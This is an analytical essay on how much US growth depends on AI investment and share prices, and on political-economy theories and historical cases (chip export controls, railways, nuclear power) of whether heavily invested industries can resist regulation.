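Knightley estimates that gains in household wealth added about $500 billion to spending over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year, equal to 0.44% of GDP. American households' financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and mid-2026, and he assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. This rate is low because the richest fifth hold most of the wealth and spend less than a cent of each extra dollar.

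This 0.44% is a level of spending, so it cannot be added to AI's share of growth. It built up over three and a half years and added little more than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Knightley also attributes the whole rise in wealth to AI, which must overstate AI's effect. But his method may be too cautious in another way, because economists usually apply such a rate to each year's spending. On that reading, the extra wealth supports about $500 billion of spending every year, or 1.5% of GDP.

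Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (August 2026) also points to a larger effect. It calculates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth did not grow in 2026 after inflation, which would take a fall of about 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December. That exceeds the direct loss in the worked example from cutting capital expenditure back to its 2025 level.

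The stock market is also much larger relative to the economy than in the last technology boom. American shares are worth 226% of annual GDP, against 132% in 2001 (IMF 2026). A 20% fall would now destroy wealth worth about 45% of GDP, or more than $14 trillion. If households cut annual spending by 1.5 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, spending would fall by about 0.7% of GDP. The drop would be somewhat smaller because foreigners own some of the shares, or larger if frightened households cut back more than usual.

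So the economy depends on AI share prices at least as much as on building data centres. For critics, this means that a policy can affect growth without stopping any construction, if it changes how much investors expect AI companies to earn.

### Would other investment take its place?

The estimates of AI's share of growth don't show how much growth the economy would have lost without AI, and Furman made this point about his own figures. He reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. Very roughly, he thought this extra growth might have replaced about half of what the boom contributed.

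Data-centre developers compete with everyone else for loans, electricity, electricians and building materials, and some of the others cancel or delay their projects, which economists call crowding out. The timing of the fall in other investment is consistent with this. By Knightley's figures, business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026. He says the technology spending "appears to have effectively cannibalised" it. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the forecasting firm Pantheon showing that investment in computer and communications equipment rose 61% in the last quarter of 2025, while investment in other equipment fell 17%. Rainey writes that data centres crowded out home building in the third quarter of 2026, when investment in housing fell 3.3%.

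But other things were holding that investment back. Knightley blames weak home building on high mortgage rates and a long rise in house prices. Factory construction fell as the 2022 CHIPS Act's subsidies for making semiconductors in the United States ended. AI borrowing may have pushed up mortgage rates a little, but nobody can tell from these figures how many houses it prevented. Furman's "half" was also an informed guess.

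How quickly other investment returned would depend on why AI spending had fallen. In late 2026 the economy was growing fast and consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year before, so the Federal Reserve had reason to raise interest rates. A modest drop in demand from data centres would have weakened the case for raising them and held down borrowing costs for builders and manufacturers. But after a crash, lenders would be wary of all borrowers, so a house builder who had lost out to data centres for two years might still not get a loan once the data centres had stopped.

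### What a slump might cost

At its October 2026 meetings in Bangkok, the IMF published three scenarios for AI. In the worst, AI disappoints or AI companies' profits fall far below expectations, and investors lose confidence. American investment drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, draws on the Wall Street Journal and reports that global growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 points lower. *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 中财网, reports that by 2028 global GDP could be 1.1% lower and American output 1.8% lower. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say which scenario was most likely.

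A 1.8% loss of US output is close to $600 billion a year. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF's main forecast has the US economy growing 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. If the loss built up evenly over those two years, growth would slow from 2.3% to about 1.4% a year. Unemployment would rise, but there would not be a recession. If nearly all of the loss came within twelve months, growth would fall to around 0.5%, and a recession would be quite possible. The main forecast already assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, so the IMF evidently thinks a moderate cooling is compatible with steady growth.

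The IMF's earlier warnings were milder. In a scenario from October 2025, a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit took only 0.4% off global growth. The two scenarios assume different shocks, so the comparison doesn't show that the danger has tripled. But one of the IMF's reasons for calm has since weakened. Its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, noted that AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of GDP since 2022, whereas technology investment grew by 1.2% of GDP in the dot-com boom of 1995 to 2000 (Carrier Management (2025)). Goldman's figure of 1.8% for 2026, which largely counts spending above the 2022 level, is well above the dot-com figure. The dot-com bust led to a shallow recession in 2001.

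A third IMF scenario is closer to what local opponents of data centres might bring about. In this scenario, AI works as promised, but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up, which slows construction. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth is weaker for a while, but the productivity gains eventually come. Refusing permits would also restrict supply, but it would reduce orders for chips, whereas a chip shortage makes companies bid against each other for them.

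### What a rule would cost

In this example, a rule makes data centres more expensive or slower to build, and the four companies spend 10% less than planned in the first year and every year after. The table shows the growth lost in the first year, starting from $730 billion and again using the 60% import share. The last column includes Furman's guess that other activity would replace about half of the loss.

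| Cut in capital expenditure | Amount | Growth lost, imports included | Growth lost, imports removed | Growth lost if other activity replaces half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $73 billion | 0.23 points | 0.09 points | 0.05 points |
| 25% | $183 billion | 0.57 points | 0.23 points | 0.11 points |
| 50% | $365 billion | 1.14 points | 0.46 points | 0.23 points |

A 10% cut in the four companies' spending would lower growth by about a tenth of a point in the first year. Investment would stay lower, but growth would return to roughly its old rate from the second year. By comparison, the BEA's routine revision in November 2026 changed its estimate of a single quarter's growth by 0.9 points (at an annual rate). The slump the IMF describes would reduce US output by about twenty times as much as the 10% cut. Even halving the four companies' spending would reduce output by about a quarter as much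 as the slump, as long as nothing else went wrong.

The calculation leaves out indirect losses. Builders who lose their jobs spend less in local shops, so the total loss would be larger than the direct one. The loss would also be concentrated in a few places. A Virginia county with thousands of construction workers could have a severe recession that hardly showed in the national figures.

The greater danger is that investors treat the rule as the first of many and sell. A 10% fall in the whole American stock market would erase about $7 trillion of wealth. If consumers again spend 1.5 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by around 0.3% of GDP, which is more than the direct loss from cutting capital expenditure by a quarter. A rule that blocked the release of a model could cause such a fall even if it didn't affect construction. But it would have to reduce expected profits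 across much of the stock market, and a requirement to pay for power lines or test models before release is unlikely to do that by itself. Officials therefore have good economic grounds to fear a collapse in AI share prices, but the growth figures give much less support for rejecting a modest rule because it might cause a recession.

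## Does investment give an industry power over government, or government power over it?

A modest rule on AI would probably do little harm to the economy, but officials act on what they expect, and they may expect much worse. Political scientists have studied this kind of caution since the 1970s. They call the power that businesses get from it structural power, and distinguish it from instrumental power, which businesses get by influencing politics directly through lobbying, donations and campaigns. Critics would need different remedies for the two. A limit on campaign donations would reduce a company's instrumental power but not a governor's fear of losing jobs.

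### Why officials restrain themselves

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, helped develop the theory that American policy comes out of bargaining among many competing groups. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he concluded that business was more than just another of these groups. As Blokland recounts in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom began with the fact that companies in a market economy make decisions such as what to build, where to build it and how many people to employ. The government cannot order a company to invest, so it has to make investing attractive with tax breaks, roads or cheap loans. Yet voters blame the government when jobs disappear. An official who understands this will often defer to business, and "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

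In "The Market as Prison" (1982), Lindblom described the loss of jobs and growth as an automatic punishment. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Some employers would dismiss workers and others would move abroad. The government would suffer even if none of them were thinking about politics, so no major party proposes such an increase. Lindblom thought the market held back change in this way without stopping it completely.

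The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from Marxist premises in a 1977 essay, *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which Jacobin republished in 2020. Other Marxists assumed that at least some capitalists understood what their class needed and steered the state towards it. Block thought that most of them understood only their own profits. His mechanism works anyway:

1. Officials need a reasonable level of economic activity. Without it, tax revenue falls, borrowing gets harder and voters turn against them.
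2. Private investment largely determines that level.
3. Each investor decides separately whether a country is a good place to put money, looking at taxes, regulation and political stability. Block calls the sum of these judgements business confidence.
4. A reform that threatens profits lowers confidence, so investment falls and unemployment rises.
5. Officials see this coming and drop the reform, or they go ahead and risk losing office.

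Block drew partly on Salvador Allende's government in Chile to describe how the last steps might go. A left-wing party wins an election, and speculators sell the currency because they expect inflation. The government can reassure them by giving up its programme. If it refuses, it has to control prices, imports and the movement of money abroad, which frightens business owners further. They stop investing, shortages spread and the government falls. Conspiracies against it may well exist, but Block considered them "basically superfluous", and he described lobbying and donations as "the icing on the cake".

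He also had to explain why governments had grown so much in the twentieth century if investors could veto reform. Part of his answer was pressure from workers. Officials weigh business confidence against popular anger, and they gain power when the state takes on new tasks, so they grant some demands in the form that offends investors least. The larger reforms came during major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so officials have little to fear from a threat to withhold it. This gave Franklin Roosevelt unusual freedom in 1933, and it helped that investors had few safer countries to move their money to.

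If Block is right, critics of AI were pressing their case at a difficult time. The American economy was growing at an annual rate above 4% in the third quarter of 2026, and officials risked losing that growth if companies cut investment. A crash would weaken the threat of withheld investment, which supports Ramzanali's advice to have reforms ready for one. Congress passed its main bank reforms after the 2008 crisis, when banks had little investment left to withhold.

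The wartime exception applies less well, even though the US government treats AI as a matter of national defence. In 2026 it lacked both conditions that, in Block's account, let wartime governments ignore business confidence: military orders that kept people employed and state control over the movement of capital.

### From business in general to AI companies

Lindblom and Block were writing about business as a whole. If every company stops investing, nothing can replace the lost investment, but if only AI companies stop, house builders and factories may replace some of it. AI accounted for about a third of growth in the first half of 2026, which gives its investors an unusually large veto for one industry, though a much smaller one than Block described. The stock market gives them some additional power, because a fall in AI shares would hurt people who have nothing to do with data centres.

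Lindblom also thought that voters rarely asked for anything business strongly opposed. Companies influenced opinion through the press, advertising and even teaching materials, so officials seldom had to choose between voters and business. AI is different, since even Sacks admitted that polls may show it to be unpopular. Officials therefore have to choose publicly, and their choices will be more informative than their behaviour in the quieter period Lindblom studied.

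Structural power depends on fear, so companies and their allies can increase it by persuading officials that the danger is greater than it is. When Sacks told the public that a reversal would risk recession, he used instrumental means to build structural power. Critics can also use persuasion, for instance by pointing out how much of the spending goes on imports.

*Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025), an article in the socialist journal Catalyst, describes a weak and a strong version of the theory that investors can veto government policy. The weak version holds only that a government cannot divide income between workers and owners however it likes, because nobody would invest if it taxed away all profit. According to the strong version, any attempt to raise workers' share above the level the market would produce leads to an investment strike, a downturn and a quick reversal of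 policy.

Applied to AI, the weak version means that companies will stop building if rules make AI unprofitable, which is hard to dispute. But it is compatible with many rules. Anyone arguing that critics have already lost needs something close to the strong version, in which even a rule that profitable companies could easily afford would deter them from investing.

### Can a government take more without getting less investment?

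*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) examined the strong version of the theory with a formal model. In the model, company owners divide their profits between reinvestment and their own consumption, and the government taxes them and supports wage earners. The result counted against the theory, because once suitable taxes are in place, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment.

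The suitable taxes apply to what owners take out of their companies for themselves, but not to what they reinvest. A tax on a company's cash flow is similar, and it lets the company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. Sinn (1989) analysed what happens when people expect the rate of such a tax to change.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and brings in $110 million a year later. The return is 10%, and the company wants at least 8%. An ordinary profits tax of 40% would take $4 million of the $10 million profit. The return would fall to 6%, so the company would not invest.

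Now suppose there is a 20% cash-flow tax instead. The company deducts the $100 million at once from its other profits and saves $20 million in tax, so the project really costs it $80 million. A year later it pays 20% of the $110 million and keeps $88 million:

return under a settled tax = (110 × 0.8) ÷ (100 × 0.8) − 1 = 10%

The government has in effect paid a fifth of the cost and taken a fifth of the proceeds. The company earns the same return as it would with no tax, so the project is still worth doing.

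But if the tax starts next year and everyone knows it, a company that invests today gets no deduction and still pays tax on the proceeds:

return when the tax is coming = (110 × 0.8) ÷ 100 − 1 = −12%

It makes sense to wait a year and then invest at 10%. Owners who expect a tax on their own consumption have a similar reason to spend now instead of investing. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore concluded that the state may depend on capital after all, but only in the dynamic sense that a policy that does not harm investment once it is in force can reduce investment while people are waiting for it.

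A long debate about an AI rule could also reduce investment, because companies might postpone projects until they knew the terms. Their lobbyists could then present the fall as proof of what the rule would do, although much of it would be temporary. Investment could fall this way even if the legislature argued for three years and passed nothing. But debate can also speed up investment, since a developer who expects a moratorium to exempt projects already under way has a good reason to start construction early.

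The model is a limited guide to AI. It concerns taxes, whereas many critics want bans or safety tests, and no deduction compensates a company for a ban. Companies can also choose between countries. In the example, the tax leaves the company's rate of return unchanged but reduces its profit from $10 million to $8 million. A company with a fixed supply of chips would rather install them where it could keep the whole $10 million.

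### Quiet issues and loud ones

Lindblom and Block explain why business has an advantage in general, but business also loses quite often. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper tried to explain when it wins and when it loses. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan, and found that managers mostly got the rules they wanted. Hardly any voters were paying attention, so politicians had nothing to gain by learning the subject. They relied on the managers' expertise, and much of the work took place in committees where business was well represented. Executive pay was different because it angered voters, so a politician could win support by opposing the managers.

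AI policy includes some issues that voters follow and others that they mostly ignore. Voters notice electricity costs because they get a bill every month, but most won't pay attention to the technical standard for testing a model before release unless something goes badly wrong. If Culpepper's argument applies to AI, companies will make concessions on who pays for power lines but get much of what they want when test procedures are drafted. That would suit residents better than AI safety advocates, whose demands mostly concern subjects that few voters follow.

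Public attention to an issue can also fade. A governor might announce conditions on data centres during a campaign, but leave an agency to write the details the following year, when the companies' lawyers are still involved but reporters have stopped covering the issue.

Culpepper's argument conflicts with Block's over how much public attention helps reform. In Block's account, it should not help much, because the voters who want a reform will also punish the government for the downturn that follows. In Culpepper's, politicians fear voters more than investors. Both could be right if the outcome depends on how visible the economic cost is. Voters notice when a rule closes a local employer, but few would notice if it lowered growth by a tenth of a point.

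### Which companies can afford to leave?

Block's scenario depends on investors being able to invest elsewhere. Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (2014), tested how much this matters by comparing the British and American bank rescues of 2008. Both governments wanted strong banks as well as weak ones to accept public money, so that taking it would not mark a bank as failing.

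In October 2008 the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and told them all to accept government capital. Some said they did not need it, but all of them took it. In Britain, HSBC refused to take part, which defeated the government's preferred plan for the whole industry. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, whereas the big American banks earned most of theirs at home and so could not risk defying the officials who would regulate them for years to come. The American government also got better terms, which gave taxpayers a share of the gains when the banks recovered.

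Culpepper and Reinke conclude that the state and the banks have structural power over each other, because the state depends on the banks to keep the economy going and the banks depend on the state for access to a market. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016), Culpepper adds that countries with bigger financial sectors had bigger bailouts relative to GDP. Size therefore made governments more likely to rescue the banks, while the banks' dependence on the home market affected the terms.

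Woll (2016) argues instead that differences in lobbying cannot explain why some countries' bailouts were more generous. She argues that the financial industry was strongest where it stayed "collectively inactive", because banks that did not organize a joint rescue left the government to carry the whole burden. If Woll is right, a small number of AI companies might be easier to deal with in a crash than a large number, because an official can at least bring them all to one meeting.

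Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could each put their next data centre in another country, but none could give up its American customers without enormous losses. According to their annual reports for 2024, Amazon made more than two-thirds of its sales in the United States, and Microsoft and Alphabet made about half. The federal government is therefore in roughly the position Paulson was in. A county that objects to a data centre has less power than Britain had over HSBC, because it provides almost none of the company's revenue.

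A company can escape a local limit on construction by building elsewhere, but a rule about which models it may sell to Americans applies wherever it trained them. For critics, this means a rule on releases should be easier to enforce than a limit on construction, provided the government of a large market is willing to pass one. Such a rule would not cover a model that the company used only internally.

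A company can also stay in the country and build less. But each hyperscaler has rivals that want its customers. When Microsoft stopped leasing in 2025, Oracle and others were building for OpenAI. A company that cut its spending to punish a government might mostly hurt itself, unless its rivals also cut theirs or the rule had made building unprofitable for all of them.

### What changes once the money is in the ground

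In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how a government can gain power over an investor, using the example of mining and oil companies in developing countries. His idea became known as the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) set out the steps in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before it invests, a company can choose among several countries, so the host offers generous terms. The company then builds a mine, which it cannot move. As the host learns how profitable the mine is and local firms learn to do some of the work, the original deal starts to look too generous. The government raises taxes or, in the extreme case, seizes the mine.

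A data centre has some of the same features. Suppose a company plans to build one in a county, spending $3 billion on the building and power equipment and $7 billion on chips. The next-best site, in another state, needs a longer power line and would cost $200 million more. The table shows the largest extra payment the county could demand before the company would prefer to leave.

| Stage | What leaving would cost the company | Largest demand it would accept |
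|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $0.2 billion for the longer power line | $0.2 billion |
| Just after opening | $3.2 billion for a new building and power line, less $1 billion from selling the old building | $2.2 billion |
| Five years later, with the chips worn out | The same $2.2 billion, less $1.5 billion saved by not refitting the old building for new chips | $0.7 billion |

The company can take its chips with it if it leaves, so their cost does not keep it in the county. The table leaves out the income the company would lose during the move, which would increase the county's bargaining power in the second stage. Even without that loss, the county's bargaining power increases elevenfold when the data centre opens. It then falls by about two-thirds as the chips wear out and the company has to decide again where to put new ones.

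When a data center's short-lived chips need replacing, the company can again threaten to leave. The county can also renegotiate at that point, and it still has more power than it did when the project began. A copper mine, by contrast, goes on producing for decades without a comparable decision about whether to reinvest.

The company's other plans can matter even more. Suppose it intends to build three more campuses in the county, each worth $300 million in taxes. If the county demands an extra $700 million and the company builds all three elsewhere, the county loses $900 million and ends up $200 million worse off. A county with no room for another campus doesn't face this risk. During a boom, most places that want data centres hope for more of them, so companies' bargaining power should weaken fastest when the building stops.

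Other equipment can be mobile as well. xAI's wheeled turbines in Memphis are much less of a hostage than a power station would be.

American law also protects investors from sudden changes in terms. Developers often sign long-term tax agreements, and a developer who has started building under a valid permit can usually finish under the old rules. A county with $2.2 billion of bargaining power may therefore have no legal way to use it. State legislatures and Congress have more freedom, particularly over matters the original agreements didn't cover.

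### How often did the bargain really turn?

The best evidence for Vernon's view comes from natural resources. In 1971 Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Eden and colleagues describe how Kennecott, which had built up allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. So even a mining company could protect itself by building alliances beforehand. In Canada, oil companies defeated the government's National Energy Program by cancelling new investments, moving their rigs out of the country and getting the US government to intervene.

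Governments found it harder to win concessions from manufacturers. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries, measuring the outcome of each bargain by the share the parent company owned. He found that bargaining power affected the result, but did not generally shift towards the host government. Where technology kept changing, the bargain shifted very slowly, and the company's power might even grow, because the host still needed the next version of the product. Kobrin notes that Vernon himself had recognised that an industry could regain its early advantage if it became more technical or needed larger plants.

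AI is changing faster than the industries Kobrin studied, and its facilities are getting larger. On this evidence, a government that wants the newest models and chips should not expect much extra power from the data centres it already has. But a county that hosts a data centre gets taxes and some jobs rather than the technology, so Kobrin's finding applies more to national governments than to local ones.

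A larger investment may not give a company much more power over a government. Fagre and Wells, in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (1982), found that a subsidiary's technology and its exports to other parts of the company affected how much of it foreigners could own, but the size of the investment appeared to have no significant effect. However, many large projects were in countries that had lenient policies to begin with. Companies may have avoided strict governments, in which case those governments never had a large project to bargain over.

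Timing also gives a government power only if the government wants to use it. Blokland describes how Tesla built a car factory in the German state of Brandenburg for around €5 billion. Production was due to begin in July 2021, but at the start of 2022 the factory still had only provisional permits, while environmental checks and appeals continued. Tesla had already spent most of the money, so the authorities could have demanded a great deal. But the state government was on Tesla's side. Ministers had staked their reputations on the factory, and the economy minister was posting photographs of it on Twitter. It opened in March 2022, after residents and environmental groups had delayed it by some months.

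### Why a few companies may be easier to regulate

Thousands of small firms are hard to regulate because a government has to find them, inspect them and prosecute the ones that cheat. Most spending on advanced AI comes from a handful of companies, so a regulator could cover it by contacting only those companies, all of which have legal departments and a great deal to lose.

There are even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. A government with authority over any of these companies can affect AI development far from its own territory.

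Large data centres are also hard to hide. If a research firm like SemiAnalysis can track their construction, a regulator with legal powers to demand documents could find out more. This advantage will shrink if developers learn to train powerful models with far fewer chips, because software leaves much less for an inspector to look at.

Concentration can also work against regulators. A small group of companies can organize its lobbying more easily than a large one, and each company matters more to the economy. But the companies often want different things. In late 2025 Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. Critics have a better chance of success when they can take advantage of such disagreements than when the industry is united.

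### Chip export controls as a test

The United States has used the concentration of chip suppliers to redirect AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. China had provided between a fifth and a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version with slower connections between chips that stayed just inside the limits. A year later the department tightened the rules to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip called the H20.

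The controls did not cause an investment slump. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, because other customers, mostly American, were waiting for every chip it could get made. Officials therefore had little reason to fear that the rules would hurt growth at home, so the case is only weak evidence that a government will defy an industry when domestic investment is at stake. It is better evidence that a government can enforce its rules, since a few rules about a few products forced the world's leading chip designer to redesign its chips twice.

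The controls weakened in 2025. In April Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States over four years. A day later it disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20, and it later wrote off $4.5 billion. The promised investment did not protect it at first. But in July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump personally, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

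In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department changed its rules accordingly in January 2026, so that it would judge applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

Huang's lobbying looks like instrumental power, but he was not the only one pressing for a change. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the H20 decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed, so China's control of a concentrated supply also helps explain the decision. Fear that lower AI investment would cause an American recession seems to have played little part.

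Smuggling also weakened the controls. The day Trump announced his decision on the H200, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Chips are small and valuable, and a reseller in a third country can pass them on. ASML's machines are much easier to track because they are as big as a bus and need the company's engineers to keep them running.

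By early 2026, the controls still applied to ASML's best machines and Nvidia's newest generation of chips, called Blackwell, but the administration had relaxed them for the previous generation of chips. It had also dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The controls were enforceable because there were few suppliers, but one of them was important enough for its chief executive to get a hearing from the president.

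### What to look for in the record

These theories lead to different expectations about the fights over AI between 2024 and 2026.

| Claim | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing investment restrains officials | Places that gain most from construction, such as Texas, restrict it least, and officials retreat when companies threaten to build less | Governments with much to lose adopt costly rules and keep them |
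| Public attention decides who wins | Companies give way on electricity bills and do well on technical rules | Companies win on subjects that voters care about, or lose on obscure ones |
| The ability to leave decides who wins | Rules on selling models last longer than limits on building in one place | Companies give up a large market to avoid a rule |
| Sunk costs give the host power | Terms get stricter after construction, especially where the company plans no more sites | Local governments make terms easier after construction |
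| Anticipation does more harm than the rule | Investment dips during the debate and recovers once the rule is in force | Investment stays low long after companies know the terms |

Comparisons between states can easily mislead. Texas might restrict data centres less because its officials fear losing them, or because its politicians dislike regulating any business. A government's change of policy is more useful evidence. If officials drop a popular rule soon after a company threatens to build elsewhere, they probably feared losing the investment. Lobbying is the better explanation if they drop it after a round of donations while the company keeps building.

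## What happened to earlier industries that seemed too important to restrain?

Railways, nuclear power and banking each once seemed too important to the American economy to restrain. Critics changed the terms on which all three operated, though it took them from a few years to several decades. Only the nuclear industry ended up building far less than it had planned, and people still argue about whether its critics or its finances were responsible.

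### Railways

Between 1865 and 1872, companies expanded the American railway network from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts railway construction at about 2.5% of GDP on average in the 1870s and 1880s, and nearly 5% at its peak in the early 1870s. The investor Tunguz (2025) puts the peak at 6%. Nobody compiled GDP figures at the time, so these are reconstructions. Goldman estimates AI investment inside the United States in 2026 at 1.8% of GDP, which is below the railways' average and about a third of their peak.

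The railways' best-organized critics were farmers in the Grange, a rural association that began in the 1860s. They objected to the prices but didn't want to stop construction, since they needed trains to sell their crops. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* explains that railways competed for long journeys but had no rivals on short ones. A farmer could therefore pay more to send grain part of the way along a line than a merchant paid for the whole distance. Large customers also got rebates.

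Midwestern legislatures passed the Granger laws in the early 1870s. In Illinois and Minnesota, according to the encyclopedia entry *Munn V. Illinois (1877)*, new commissions fixed maximum freight rates and banned discrimination between customers. The railroads sued, and some warned they would stop building. Minnesota repealed its rate law in 1875, Wisconsin in 1876 and Iowa in 1878.

These repeals are weaker evidence than they seem for Block's theory that governments drop reforms when investment falls, because the fall had another cause. In September 1873 Jay Cooke's bank, which had put depositors' money into an unfinished line to the Pacific, closed. Within two years, Ahamed writes, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had stopped. Companies would have stopped building in Wisconsin whatever its legislature did, and legislators may have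 blamed their law for a slump it did not cause. Illinois kept its law. It had Chicago, which no large railway in the region could easily avoid.

The Supreme Court upheld the Illinois approach in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about the price of storing grain, ruling seven to two that a state could regulate property "clothed with a public interest". In 1886 the court took much of this power away, ruling in the *Wabash* case that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed their borders, which included most of the important traffic. Congress had considered more than 150 railway bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, and then passed one.

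The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 made railways the first industry under federal regulation. It required "reasonable and just" rates and created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission could strike down an unfair rate but had no clear power to set a new one. If it rejected a charge of $1.00, the railway could try 95 cents, and the commission would have to consider that rate separately.

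The railways also won fifteen of sixteen Supreme Court cases over the Interstate Commerce Commission's rate rulings, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. In 1897 the court confirmed that the commission could not set rates, and Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that it could no longer do "anything of an effective character". By the end of the decade the commission did little more than collect statistics and monitor published fares, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*.

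In the Hepburn Act of June 1906, Congress gave the commission power to set maximum rates, but only after it had held a hearing and rejected the existing rate. Gordon's *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* notes that the act set no standard for a reasonable rate, which left the courts to apply their own. By then, 33 years after the crash and 19 years after the first federal law, companies had already built most of the track the country would ever have.

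Finance caused the bust of 1873, but the regulation came from political pressure, some of it from inside the industry. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway managers wanted federal rules because price wars were ruining them. The 1887 act is partly evidence against his argument, since it banned "pooling", the agreements by which railways shared out traffic to keep prices up. The Elkins Act of 1903, which prohibited rebates, supports his argument better, because railways backed it after growing tired of paying them.

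### Nuclear power

Nuclear construction was never as large as the railway boom. In 1980 the privately owned utilities, which supplied about three-quarters of American electricity, spent $24.6 billion on new plant of every kind. That was just under 0.9% of GDP, and reactors were only part of it. Defenders of nuclear power said less about the investment than about the electricity shortage they thought the country would soon face.

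The nuclear boom began with a sales campaign. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. It succeeded, and utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967 alone, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Critics won some early fights against the nuclear industry. Protests played a vital part in ending two projects in 1963 and 1964, one in the middle of New York City and one near the San Andreas fault in California. Later in the decade, environmentalists objected that the warm water power stations discharged into rivers could harm fish. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, said it had no authority over water temperature. Utilities resisted too, until they found that lawsuits and delays cost more than cooling towers.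 By 1971 most new inland plants had cooling systems, which critics had won before any regulator was willing to require them.

Their biggest legal victory came in July 1971. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had put off doing this in its licensing hearings until March 1971, partly because it thought the country urgently needed the power stations. Environmentalists sued over a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) that a power crisis "must not be used to create a blackout of environmental consideration", and did not try to decide whether one was coming.

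This is close to a direct test of whether economic necessity excuses an industry from the law, and the industry lost. Under its new chairman, James Schlesinger, the commission decided not to appeal. Schlesinger told an industry meeting not to expect the agency to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. Utilities feared long delays but still ordered 79 reactors in 1972 and 1973, more than in the two best years of the 1960s.

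The collapse came soon afterwards. The figures below are from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 251 | 100 |

The 100 cancelled nuclear reactors made up 45% of the capacity that utilities had ordered. About $10 billion had gone into them, and electricity customers and taxpayers bore most of the loss. Utilities had not started building 82 of them.

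### Who stopped the reactors?

The utilities gave mainly economic reasons for cancelling the reactors. They cited lower demand forecasts for 52 of them, trouble raising money for 44 and regulation for 38. Most cancellations had more than one reason, and regulation was never the only one. State authorities directly forced six cancellations by refusing permission.

The demand figures are persuasive. Until the early 1970s, utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, enough to double it in ten years. After the 1973 oil embargo raised energy prices and slowed the economy, the forecasts fell steadily, reaching 1.8% to 4.2% by 1982, depending on the region. At 3% a year, demand grows by only a third in a decade. Orders for new reactors had almost stopped by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania turned many more people against nuclear power.

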